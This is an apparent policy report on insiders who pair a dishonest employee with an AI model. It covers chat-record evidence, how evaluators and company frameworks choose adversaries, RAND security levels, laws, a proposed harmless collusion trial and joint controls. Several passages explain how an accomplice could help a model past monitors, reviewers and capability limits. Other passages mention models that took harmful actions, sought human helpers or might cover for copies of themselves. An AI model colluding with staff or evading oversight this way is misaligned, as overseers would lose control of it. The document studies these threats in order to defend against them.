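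These episodes make it plausible that a chatbot could find willing helpers, but they are weaker evidence about insiders. The people involved were members of the public who could do little to an AI company's systems, and some were in a very fragile state of mind. An engineer with the same belief and access to those systems could do far more damage than James or the younger Gavalas, who had no such access.

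### Chat records as evidence

Questions to a chatbot often survive as a timestamped record in the user's own words, whereas asking another person for criminal advice usually leaves no written record. Such records are very useful to prosecutors, who may have to prove what a defendant knew or intended. According to the arrest announcement in the Akhter case, Muneeb asked about system logs roughly one minute after he deleted a Homeland Security database. The subject and timing of that question would make it difficult to explain as idle curiosity.

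A chatbot's objections may be just as damaging. If the chatbot did warn the engineer in the Dorsia case, he will find it harder to argue that he thought he was allowed to take the information. A safeguard that fails to stop someone can still help show that they knew they were doing something wrong.

Suspects may also wrongly assume that such conversations are confidential. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled in *United States v. Heppner*, a fraud case, that attorney–client privilege did not protect material the defendant had prepared with Claude, because Claude is not a lawyer and the defendant had shared his thoughts with a commercial service.

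Chat records also have weaknesses as evidence, because investigators must prove who typed the messages. In the OpenAI case the account was linked to the suspect's wife, so the FBI needed technical identifiers to connect it to him. Asking a question also proves less than acting, since a novelist or a security guard might ask how people hide recorders. Both criminal cases therefore rely on other evidence too, including camera footage in one and server activity in the other. The Akhter indictment also quotes remarks the brothers made aloud to each other during the deletions.

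No published account describes anyone detecting an incident in time from chat records. Investigators or lawyers looked at the conversations only after staff found a recorder, databases disappeared, or an engineer left for a competitor. Investigators had used workplace logs in much the same way in the older bank fraud cases. An organisation that wanted an earlier warning would need a person or system to read conversations as they happen, which would considerably reduce its employees' privacy.

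AI companies face a similar problem with their own models, on a far larger scale. When Anthropic searched for incidents like the four it had reported, a first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring about its accuracy, and it found no others as severe. But Claude was checking the work of Claude models, which may share its blind spots.

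### Whether any case shows a shared aim

In all five cases where a person had the harmful aim, including the Mexican breach and the Colorado lawsuit, the AI system answered questions, wrote things down or followed instructions. Nobody has produced evidence that it was more than a tool, or that it pursued the theft, the bugging or the sabotage once the user stopped asking. The Mexican case comes closest to the obedient model described earlier, which helps even when it has evidence that its help is harmful.

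No incident in this set shows a person and a model knowingly working towards the same forbidden goal. Mythos 5 had such a goal, but the person it approached refused. James and his chatbot talked as if they had a common purpose, and the lawsuit against Google alleges something similar. But sharing a purpose in any useful sense requires the model to have a goal of its own, and neither case includes evidence of that beyond the conversation itself.

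Five cases can't show that such partnerships are rare. Even if the cases were a random sample of crimes committed with AI help, finding no such partnership among five would be compatible with a true share as high as 45% (0.55⁵ is about 5%). They are also far from random. Most became known as AI cases because somebody recovered the conversations. A person who runs a downloaded model on a private computer leaves no records with an AI company and may also have removed the model's safeguards.

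A real partnership might also be hard to recognise from a transcript. If a model had its own reasons for wanting a payment to go through and helped a dishonest clerk arrange it, the log would show only a clerk asking for help and an assistant providing it. Investigators would probably stop once they had a culprit with a motive. To learn more, they would have to give the same model the same task without the clerk's encouragement and see what it did, as the AI Security Institute did when it replayed the attack on the maintainer. Prosecutors have little reason to run that experiment, since they can convict the clerk without it.

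## How red teams and evaluators choose the adversary they test

Before running a test, evaluators have to decide who the adversary is. Typical misuse tests involve a hostile person and a model that complies or is tricked, while typical misalignment tests involve a hostile model and honest staff around it.

### Separate tests for people and for models

Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) covers sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative, and excludes threats in which people who intend harm play a central role. METR's outside review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), has the same scope, and a footnote sets aside dangers such as helping novices to make biological weapons. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, explain that the company's safety policy had until then applied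 mainly to serious misuse by people, and that the pilot was practice for possible future obligations.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers both dangers in separate chapters. The chapter on sabotage describes a model that uses its broad access inside an organisation to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions. Against this, Anthropic relies on audits of the model's goals and on monitoring and security within the company. A chapter on weapons describes individuals or small groups with limited resources who get help from a model. Here Anthropic relies mainly on filters that block dangerous answers, vetting for users who are exempt from the filters, and protection against theft of the model.

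The sabotage chapter discusses collusion only between AI models. Anthropic uses Claude models to grade and monitor other Claude models, which might cover for one another, so its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts themselves and saw no sign of deliberate tampering. This is a reasonable check on the models, but it assumes that the researchers are honest.

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 describes how red teams inside and outside the company attacked the safeguards meant to stop people from using the models for hacking. Anthropic concluded that breaking the safeguards was extremely difficult, though not impossible.

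In Amazon's trial of weapons planning, Gupta and colleagues defined the adversary narrowly, as someone with a little scientific training. Participants in the biological scenarios needed at least one college course in a subject such as microbiology, but could not have a biology degree or equivalent experience. Each participant played a character with a life history and motives based on real attackers. Gupta and colleagues chose non-experts because companies' safety frameworks largely call for them, but the rule excludes experienced laboratory technicians, who may be more dangerous insiders.

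Evaluators who worry about the model's own behavior tend to test it with an ordinary user. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) proposes a method for AI systems that handle classified documents. In its example, an intelligence agency's assistant has 11 pages of notes from a top-secret briefing, and some lines have no classification marking. An analyst cleared only for secret material, one level lower, asks for a summary. The assistant should leave out the unmarked lines, suggest markings for them and ask a human specialist to check. If it treats the unmarked lines as unclassified, it may leak top-secret material.

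The evaluator identifies the permissions that each wrong answer would require, then removes any that the right answer does not need. In this case, the evaluator removes the assistant's permission to edit the notes and to summarise unmarked lines. The analyst has asked a routine question and isn't trying to get anything improperly.

Phuong, Jenner and colleagues (2026), in *GDM AI Control Roadmap*, likewise treat all of Google DeepMind's human employees as trusted.

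Some frameworks cover dishonest staff, but as a separate problem. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) has a section on employees and contractors who might misuse, steal or maliciously alter a company's internal models. It notes that leading developers have admitted they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service. Most of the evidence it calls for would go to regulators in confidence, because the details could help a malicious insider. Companies may therefore have run unpublished tests in which dishonest staff are the adversary.

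### Why evaluators separate them

Testing one adversary at a time makes results easier to interpret. If a hostile model gets past a safeguard while everyone else is honest, the developer knows to retrain the model or strengthen the safeguard. If a person and a model get past it together, the cause might be the model's skill, the person's access or a reviewer's trust in a colleague, and each has a different remedy.

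It is also much cheaper, because a trial with people requires recruitment, pay and ethical review. The number of combinations also grows quickly. An evaluator worried about five kinds of dishonest employee and four kinds of misbehaving model has nine adversaries to test separately, but 20 possible pairs.

Misalignment tests also often make conservative assumptions about the model. The evaluator may assume that it wants to do harm, tries as hard as it can and cooperates perfectly with its copies. Few real models are likely to be that bad, so a safeguard that stops such a model has a safety margin, which may be large enough to cover a human helper as well. But an employee could also provide a badge and the authority to approve the model's work, and assuming that the model is malicious doesn't account for either.

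### What the separate tests can miss

The most important gap is in the evidence about what a model cannot do. In February 2026 Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 to be very low, and many of its arguments relied heavily on the limits of the model's abilities. The model was unreliable on long, complex tasks, so it would probably make a visible mistake before it did serious damage. An employee who wanted the sabotage to succeed could correct some of those mistakes, much as the developers in the William & Mary hacking contest helped their agent when it got stuck.

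Anthropic considers one case in which a person has helped the model beforehand: a skilled attacker has tampered with its training data. It says its safeguards might then be somewhat less effective, because the data could contain detailed instructions. It doubts how much these would help, since the model would still have to adapt to circumstances the attacker had not foreseen. This is a fair point about instructions written months earlier, but an accomplice on the staff could respond to events as they happened.

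Anthropic also did not expect to give the model greater security permissions than a single employee has, at least without further safeguards. This limit is sensible for a model acting alone, but it does not cover the combined permissions of a model and an employee.

Tests of misuse can also overlook insiders because developers design many safeguards for outside customers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that filters meant to stop people from getting help with biological weapons had not run on the platforms where it collects human feedback on its models. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. These people were insiders, though the term does not imply that they meant harm. A red team that attacked only the public product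 would not have found the problem.

*Misalignment or misuse?* argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. A misalignment score does not measure this added risk.

A test for one kind of adversary can also provide evidence about another. Evaluators test models' hacking ability largely because a hostile user might ask a model to hack. But in its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that the models' own behavior in incidents during such evaluations had increased its uncertainty about risk.

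Outside reviewers depend on honest staff too. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about how it had trained and tested its models, then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It had completed only one interview by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One of its questions was whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its motives. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible, but looked again when METR asked for details and found that this might be wrong. This looks like an honest mistake, which METR uncovered with the help of staff who were willing to correct it. METR would have been much less likely to uncover a lie told by an employee who controlled the relevant records.

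### Which safeguards should survive an accomplice

An organisation can learn a lot about its dependence on honest staff without running a new trial. It can list every point where a safeguard relies on a person's decision, then recalculate the existing result as if that person were helping the adversary.

Suppose an automated monitor flags 80% of a model's harmful actions, and a reviewer recognises 90% of the flagged actions as harmful. Together they stop 72% of the harmful actions (0.8 × 0.9), but none if the reviewer is the model's accomplice. Suppose instead that two such reviewers see every flag separately, make independent mistakes, and can each halt the work. The system then stops about 79% if both are honest (0.8 × 0.99), and still stops 72% if one is corrupt. A test that assumes honest staff would show only the seven-point gain from adding the second reviewer, which might not seem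 enough to justify hiring one.

The same exercise gives rough answers for other safeguards:

| Safeguard | Should its tested strength survive one dishonest employee? |
|---|---|
| A technical limit, such as a cap on data leaving the network | Yes, if no single employee can change the limit |
| Withholding a permission from the model | Yes, unless the employee has that permission or can grant it |
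| Two separate reviewers, either of whom can stop the work | Mostly, because one honest reviewer is enough |
| Reports from staff who notice odd behaviour | Partly, because the accomplice will keep quiet but colleagues may not |
| A single reviewer who approves the model's work | No, if the reviewer is the accomplice |
| Evidence that the model lacks a necessary skill | No, if the employee has the skill |

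In the classified notes example, the assistant cannot summarise unmarked lines however the analyst words the request, so that protection should hold even if the analyst is dishonest. But the human specialist who confirms the markings could still release top-secret material by approving incorrect markings.

Anthropic's safeguards against sabotage include several of these types. Controls on outgoing network traffic would make it harder for any person or AI to copy a model out of the company. The company also requires a person to review code before it enters a shared codebase, and relies on employees to report surprising behaviour. It admits it has put only modest effort into checking how reliable those reports are.

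Anthropic also argues that a harmful plan would need to spread to many copies of the model, and that at least one of the people working with those copies would probably notice. One accomplice hardly weakens this argument if hundreds of employees are using the copies, but weakens it a great deal if the accomplice is running most of them.

These calculations keep the monitor's own rate at 80%, although evaluators would normally have measured that rate against a model working alone. To find out whether a person's help changes it, evaluators need an experiment that includes both a person and a model.

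### A framework for measuring harmful uplift

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that such experiments should be a standard part of AI safety testing. It calls on developers to measure harmful capability uplift, which is how much more harm a person could do with a frontier model than with the tools already available. Benchmarks do not measure this because they test a model without a user. Studies with human raters use people only to judge the model's output. Red-teaming exercises usually stop once the model produces something harmful, without testing whether a user could act on it or could have found it with a search engine.

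They recommend at least three experimental conditions: people working with ordinary tools, the model working alone, and people working with the model. The Amazon trial and many others have no model-only condition, so they cannot separate the person's contribution from the model's.

If *H* is the score of people alone, *AI* the score of the model alone and *HAI* the score of the two together, the framework uses two ratios:

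*U = HAI ÷ H*

*S = HAI ÷ max(H, AI)*

*U* measures uplift and *S* measures synergy, two comparisons that an earlier review by some of the same researchers distinguished. *U* is infinite when nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite *U* as a warning that the model has given people a wholly new ability, which deserves the closest scrutiny. In a small trial, the warning could easily be false. If 2% of people can do a task unaided, there is a 13% chance that none of 100 unaided participants will succeed (0.98¹⁰⁰), and a 60% chance that none of 25 will.

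Vaccaro and colleagues think that missing a catastrophic danger is worse than raising a false alarm, so they ask for at least 95% power (a 95% chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size) instead of the usual 80%. To call a model safe, a developer would have to show that any effect fell within limits set in advance, and a statistically insignificant difference would not be enough. This is a much better standard than many existing trials meet. However, the researchers' example of an effect worth detecting, fivefold uplift, is impossible to observe if more than 20% of people succeed unaided.

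Trials of this kind use safe stand-ins for dangerous tasks. To choose them, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest describing each task by features such as its complexity and the expertise it requires, then calculating how similar the safe task is to the dangerous one. In their example, a similarity score of 0.78 implies an 88% chance that the stand-in is a good enough guide. The numbers are illustrative, and the same formula would give a 68% chance even to a stand-in with zero similarity, so it is not yet fit to rely on. To calibrate it, researchers would have to measure uplift on many pairs of safe and dangerous tasks. They could do this only where the dangerous task is fairly mild, and would then have to assume that the pattern holds for the worst ones.

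Evasion of oversight is easier to study safely than weapons work, because an organisation can plant a harmless problem and test whether its reviewers notice it. The framework would need to add a measure of how often the participants get caught.

### A harmless trial with three arms

According to Romero-Severson and colleagues, the concept of uplift is clear only once researchers have described the actor, the actor's motives and the available resources. The purchasing officer who wanted to steer contracts to a relative's company would be a suitable adversary to test.

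Suppose a museum needs display cases and has bids from six suppliers. The museum and suppliers are fictional, so nobody can lose any money. Under the museum's written rules, one bid is clearly the best. Each team has a secret assignment to recommend a different supplier and get the recommendation approved.

In the first arm, a volunteer with office experience works alone with a search engine and ordinary software. In the second, a model works alone with the same documents, assignment and time limit. In the third, a volunteer works with the model. The researchers randomly assign volunteers to the first or third arm. Reviewers may question any team in writing, so that the format does not reveal which teams include a person.

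All three arms face the same reviewers, and every reviewer sees the same mixture of work from each arm. Otherwise, a lenient reviewer who saw mostly pairs would make pairs look like stronger adversaries. Reviewers would also become unnaturally suspicious if every recommendation were dishonest, so the researchers mix in nine honest recommendations for each dishonest one. They also use the honest ones to measure the rate of false alarms, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every plot but be useless to a real museum.

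The primary outcome is undetected completion, which requires a team to submit a valid recommendation for its assigned supplier, get it approved and escape notice in a second check a week later. The researchers record completion and detection separately as well. With 100 teams in each arm, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Arm | Completed the recommendation | Caught | Completed undetected |
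|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Model alone | 70 | 55 | 15 |
| Person and model | 60 | 35 | 25 |

If the researchers counted only completed recommendations, the pair would look weaker than the model alone, with a synergy ratio of 0.86 (60 ÷ 70). On undetected completion, the pair does better than either one alone, with an uplift ratio of 2.5 (25 ÷ 10) and a synergy ratio of about 1.7 (25 ÷ 15). An organisation that had tested the person and the model only separately would have prepared for an adversary that succeeds 15% of the time, when the pair succeeds 25% of the time.

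Telling 10% from 25% with 80% power, at the usual 5% significance level, takes roughly 100 teams per arm. The 95% power that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend would take about 165. Comparing the pair with the model alone is harder because the gap is smaller. Telling 15% from 25% with 80% power takes about 250 teams per arm. With only 100, the ten-point gap in the table could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval is about −1 to 21 points. The researchers could use fewer volunteers by running the model more often. About 600 runs of the model and 150 pairs would give roughly the same power as 250 of each, though somebody would have to review the extra runs.

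A fourth arm could test the assumption of trusted staff in another way. The researchers would give the secret assignment only to the model, and the volunteer working with it would believe that the task was to find the best supplier. The volunteer would be honest but might unwittingly help the model. If such teams often got the wrong recommendation approved, the organisation would know that honest staff are not enough to prevent it.

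### Cost, ethics and realism

The basic trial would be fairly cheap. With 100 teams per arm, it would need 200 volunteers, who would cost £24,000 if each worked four hours at £30 an hour. Reviewers would read 300 dishonest recommendations and 2,700 honest ones. At ten minutes each, this would take 500 hours and cost £20,000 at £40 an hour. Researchers' salaries, bonuses and computing would add a good deal, but the total should still be far below the $1.9 million cost of the eight-week laboratory trial.

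Even so, a developer may not want to repeat the trial for every model. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using a new model's benchmark scores to predict its uplift, and running a new trial mainly when the prediction crosses a danger threshold. To make good predictions, researchers would need results from many earlier trials. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations on harmful tasks, but data are available for only one.

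Keeping the first arm free of AI is also difficult. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risks, warns that search engines now include AI, that participants may use chatbots after hours and that people who know each other may share what they learn. A single supervised session on the researchers' computers would prevent most of this, but it would also give participants little practice with the model. Vaccaro and colleagues list such practice among the conditions likely to increase uplift.

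The model may refuse to play the adversary, so a low success rate could mean either that the person and model were easy to catch or that the model would not take part. To tell these apart, researchers should run the trial both with and without the model's safeguards if they can.

The reviewers need ethical protection as much as the volunteers do. They should consent beforehand to reviewing some dishonest work, without knowing which work it is, and be told afterwards. If they are real employees, their managers should not see individual results, because a reviewer who feared for their job might reject everything doubtful and spoil the measurement. In the fourth arm, the volunteers should also be told afterwards that the model misled them.

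The successful submissions are sensitive too, because they are a collection of deceptions that worked. Researchers can publish the rates and keep the submissions private. For such studies, Vaccaro and colleagues want national AI safety institutes to offer secure preregistration, with independent experts checking the method before data collection. To improve its reviews, the organisation under test would need a description of how the successful teams worked, but it should be cautious about sharing that description more widely.

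Realism is the hardest problem, because volunteers have little to lose. Researchers could pay a bonus for undetected success and deduct part of it if volunteers are caught, which would at least give them a reason to be cautious. The reviewers would also have no history with the volunteers. To build some trust, the volunteers could first do a week of honest work with the reviewers, but 40 more hours for each of 200 people would add £240,000, more than five times the basic cost of volunteers and reviewers combined.

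The researchers also formed the pairs themselves, so the trial cannot measure how hard it is for a dishonest person and a willing model to find each other. The 25% in the example is the success rate of a team that already exists. A result from an imaginary museum would not apply directly to a bank's payments or an AI company's code. Each organisation would have to repeat the trial with its own reviewers and a harmless version of its own work, and it might well prefer not to publish a bad result.

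## Whom company frameworks, security standards and laws treat as the threat

Amazon's evaluators tested people with little scientific training largely because companies' safety frameworks call for it. The adversaries that such documents name therefore influence which attacks people prepare for. Most of the main documents cover a dishonest employee, a misaligned model or both, but nearly all treat the two separately.

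### Insider rules written for people

US government agencies run programmes to catch insiders who might leak, steal or sabotage. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the AI-testing organisation Apollo Research and at the AI Policy Network, argue that these programmes have a gap because most of the rules behind them describe an insider as a human being. Section 951 of the 2017 defence authorisation act and Defense Department Instruction 5205.16 refer to "a person", and the manual for contractors who handle classified information uses the word "personnel". Meanwhile, the government has put AI models on classified networks, and the military's AI platform, GenAI.mil, has more than 1.3 million users. An agency may therefore be required to watch an analyst for signs of disloyalty but not the AI agent that the analyst works with.

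This gap is limited, because agencies' other rules for approving and securing software also apply to AI systems, and the person in a mixed team is an insider under every one of these definitions, however much a model helped. But the rules may not require anyone to examine the person's conduct and the model's together.

Pistillo and colleagues go further and call the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind, because both fit the definition of an insider risk. But two risks can fit the same definition and still need different precautions, as fire and flood do.

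A stricter test is whether the same safeguards work equally well against people and models. Withholding a permission stops a person and a model alike, but prison deters only the person, and a second reviewer adds less protection when both reviewers are copies of one model. Even the memorandum's recommendations differ from ordinary personnel security. Pistillo and colleagues want agencies to test each model adversarially in the setting where it will work, which no agency could do with its analysts. They also want agencies to monitor each model continuously and add controls that would prevent harm even if it got past the tests and the monitor.

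The memorandum also suggests that AI may pose a higher risk than people, because agencies already have working programmes for people. Whether it does depends on how often models in government service would misbehave, which nobody has measured. The memorandum relies mostly on laboratory tests and acknowledges that models may behave differently in real use.

The argument justifies widening the legal definition of an insider, but the memorandum covers only a model acting alone. An agency that just added models to its list of insiders could investigate a clerk and the clerk's AI assistant separately, find nothing alarming in either case, and miss that the two were working together.

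### RAND's security levels

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both describe some of their security targets using a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). The report drew on interviews with 32 experts to define five levels of protection against the theft of a model's weights. Each level is meant to stop stronger attackers than the level below it.

| Level | Typical attacker | Rough size of the attack | Insiders |
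|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyist hacker | One person, several days, $1,000 | Not covered |
| 2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Not covered |
| 3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Covered |
| 4 | Leading state-sponsored group | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Covered |
| 5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Covered |

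RAND's level 3 is the first to cover insiders, with "company employees" as the example. Level 2 leaves them out, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Level 3 requires reducing the number of people with access to the weights, authorisation by several people for sensitive uses, an insider-threat programme, and two independent layers of security.

RAND put insiders at level 3 with criminal groups because it judged that stopping either takes a similar investment. Insiders have much less money and expertise than the criminals, but much more access. A capable AI model can make up for the missing expertise. In 2026, AI agents solved RAND's own practice cyberattacks for less than $20. A defended company is a much harder target, but the assumption that an employee acting alone lacks skill still looks weaker than it did in 2024.

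Level 3 includes all the measures needed against either kind of attacker, but a team might still get past them. Suppose one barrier stops criminals because they have no badge, and another stops employees because they lack technical skill. An employee with a badge could get through both with the help of a model that has the skill. Levels 4 and 5 should protect better against such a team because they are meant to stop foreign intelligence services, which can recruit an employee and supply their own experts.

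RAND later extended the scale to the techniques that make AI models better or cheaper. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted 20 experts and found that these techniques are harder to protect than weights, partly because someone can reveal one in a short conversation. They kept the 2024 description of insiders as people with a lot of access and little expertise.

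Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also warn that a coding assistant with broad access to a company's files might show an employee material that the employee has no right to see. They describe this as an accident in which both the assistant and the employee are unwitting, but a dishonest employee could also take advantage of it. At level 4, they would ban coding assistants that run on outside computers and require two people, or a team, for access to the most sensitive ideas. An AI agent could not serve as the second person, which will matter more as companies hand routine approvals to AI.

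### How AI companies describe insiders

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July comes closest to naming people and AI systems together as a threat. The company plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for concerning behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". Searching the same logs for both would at least give investigators the evidence they need to recognise a person and an AI system working together.

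The policy's recommendations for the whole industry include ensuring that even "malicious employees" with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. Developers should take into account internal tools that have fewer restrictions than public products. The policy lists misaligned AI separately, but that item covers systems that could commit sabotage "if directed toward this goal, either deliberately or inadvertently", which would include a model that an employee directs.

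These recommendations on malicious employees apply only when AI can replace a company's entire research staff at a competitive cost or has dramatically accelerated AI progress. A model could be a very useful accomplice well before then. Anthropic also says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

In May 2025, under an earlier policy, Anthropic narrowed the scope of its ASL-3 security standard, the set of protections it was about to apply to its most capable models. The standard already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and a new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. A company may reasonably admit that it can't yet stop such people, but if AI can make an ordinary employee sophisticated, the exclusion will apply to more people even if the text stays the same.

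Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes controls that should prevent employees from "accidentally" running agents with weaker safeguards. The same controls might also stop an employee who deliberately runs such an agent as an accomplice, provided that no single employee can switch them off. Internal models need this protection most, because some are never released to the public, and only insiders can misuse an unreleased model unless somebody steals it. According to The Next Web, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had one such model and no plans to release it.

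The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bases safeguards on what a model can do. Models that reach the "High" threshold need safeguards before release, and those that reach "Critical" also need them during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, welcomes its attention to misaligned models inside the company but calls the proposed safeguards against them inadequate. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

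OpenAI's later publications also focus on the model. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, and includes guidelines on investigating "misalignment incidents". *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, has separate headings for models used inside the company and models released to the public. The internal heading covers testing alignment and monitoring behaviour, and only the external one mentions misuse.

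Headings are a rough guide to what a company does. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI now monitors every internal use of a model that involves tools. This monitoring could also catch a dishonest employee, depending on what the monitor looks for. In the case of the recorder at OpenAI, a monitor that looked only for misbehaviour by the internal agent would probably have found nothing wrong with the agent's alleged answers about meeting rooms.

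The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has separate thresholds for misuse and misalignment. For several misuse thresholds, it recommends security roughly equal to RAND's level 2, which does not cover insiders. For its automated AI research thresholds, it recommends higher levels, which include protection against insiders. But Google DeepMind's control roadmap assumes that all staff are trustworthy, so the company's plans for dishonest employees and for misaligned models are also largely separate.

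### Laws and codes

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says company frameworks served as a foundation for AI legislation in California, New York and the European Union, so an adversary missing from the frameworks could easily be missing from the laws too. The laws have also influenced company frameworks. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices align with the Californian and European rules. The document defines systemic risk as severe harm from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of OpenAI's most advanced models, the same four activities that California's law lists.

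The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it promise to protect their models from insider threats, which include sabotage by a model and a model's attempts to copy itself to outside systems. Apollo's complaint about US rules therefore doesn't apply to the Code. But the Code still requires separate measures for people and models, with background checks for staff and isolated computing environments for models. It also asks developers to consider whether a model tends to collude with other AI systems, and leaves them to decide whether to consider collusion with people.

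California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must explain how they protect unreleased weights from "internal or external parties", which includes dishonest employees, and how they handle risks from their own use of models, including the risk that a misaligned model gets around oversight.

A team of the two could fall between its definitions. For SB 53, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model does one of three things:

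- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- commits a cyberattack or a serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Suppose an employee and a model carry out a ruinous cyberattack together. The attack involves no such weapon, and a court might decide that the employee's role counted as meaningful human supervision. The last item could still apply if the model also evaded its developer's control. If the model simply did what the employee asked, on a system it had permission to use, the case would be much harder to fit into the list. The employee would still be subject to ordinary criminal law, but the developer might not have to plan for such an attack under SB 53.

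By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, and none had become law. According to Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. If an employee planned a theft with a model, the developer's liability could depend on whose intention counts, since the employee intended the theft and the developer did not. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could question staff and examine models without working for the executives they were checking.

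### Measures that cover both parties

An organisation can adapt several ordinary controls to cover a person and an AI system acting together, without waiting for a law that names such teams.

#### Separate identities, joined records

If an agent works under its user's login, nobody can tell afterwards which of them did what. Giving every agent its own account solves this but splits the evidence between two accounts. Each record of an agent's work should therefore include the name of the person whose request started it.

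The organisation can then treat a person and any agent working on that person's request as a single party. In the payments office, a clerk whose assistant entered a payment could not approve it, because no party may approve its own work. The rule has to apply to each task separately, because if 50 employees shared one assistant and the organisation linked all of them to everything the assistant did, none of them could approve any of its payments. When an employee leaves, the organisation should also stop any tasks the employee's agents are still carrying out.

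The main drawback is the loss of privacy. Records of who asked an assistant for what will include questions about illness, grievances and job-hunting. The organisation can limit the harm by storing only the name and the action in the ordinary log, and by requiring a stated reason and a second person's consent before anyone reads the conversation.

#### Joint approval

Anthropic said in 2024 that it planned to remove standing access to its model weights. Staff who needed access would have to justify it and get approval for temporary access. An organisation could apply the same rule to agents, with approval from someone who neither directs the agent nor works for the person who does.

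Reviewing everything this way would be very slow. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes to its software each week and a second review takes half an hour. Reviewing every change would take 500 hours a week, which is more than 12 full-time employees can work. Reviewing only the 2% that affect security or money would take 10 hours. But if agents increase the number of changes tenfold, reviewing just these sensitive changes would take 100 hours, and a tired reviewer may start approving them without reading them. A company that uses agents to speed up its work therefore has to hire more reviewers, define "sensitive" more narrowly or accept delays.

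#### Monitoring

Monitoring can take a lot of computing as well as staff time. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. For most organisations, false alarms may be a bigger concern.

Suppose 1,000 employees each have 20 conversations with an AI assistant every working day, or about five million a year. A monitor that wrongly flags one innocent conversation in 1,000 would raise about 5,000 false alarms a year. One reviewer could just about handle them at 15 minutes each, but would be reading thousands of innocent employees' private conversations, perhaps to catch a single plot. Monitoring only the conversations that lead to an action on a sensitive system would greatly reduce the number of false alarms, but it would miss a plotter who only asks for advice.

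#### Leave and rotation

At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compulsory holidays and rotating duties, but AI agents could defeat these controls. If an employee's agents keep working during the holiday, the person covering may find everything already done and never look at the accounts. The organisation would have to pause the agents too, or give the replacement full control of them. Either step slows the work down, but also shows how much the organisation has come to depend on one person and their agents.

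#### Protected reporting

A reporting channel is useless if its only recipient is part of the plot. Anthropic's policy lets staff report possible breaches anonymously and choose who receives the report. The choices include at least one executive who does not work under the officer in charge of the policy. Reports about that officer can go to a board member. The company also promises to protect staff who make reports from retaliation.

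California's legal protection is narrower. SB 53's main whistleblower provisions cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An executive's assistant who noticed an engineer's unusual interest in a meeting room would probably have to rely on other laws or on the company's promise. An organisation worried about mixed teams should protect everyone, including contractors, and tell staff that they can report a strange request from an AI system as they would one from a colleague.

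The channel could also accept reports from AI agents. In the Dorsia case, the chatbot allegedly warned only the suspect. An agent that could alert a compliance officer would be a less reliable accomplice. However, Claude's false murder tip to the Philadelphia police shows why a person should check such reports before acting on them. Employees may also stop asking an assistant whether something is allowed if they think the question could start an investigation, which would cost the organisation some of the honest conversations that prevent wrongdoing.

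#### How far to go

RAND's levels give some idea of how quickly the burden of security grows. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that levels 1 and 2, which already include protection for whistleblowers, impose little on an organisation, while level 3 noticeably limits how people work. Level 4 adds reviews of what staff publish on social media, a duty to report certain relationships and strict rules on foreign travel. Level 5 bans remote work on the protected ideas and includes living quarters on site.

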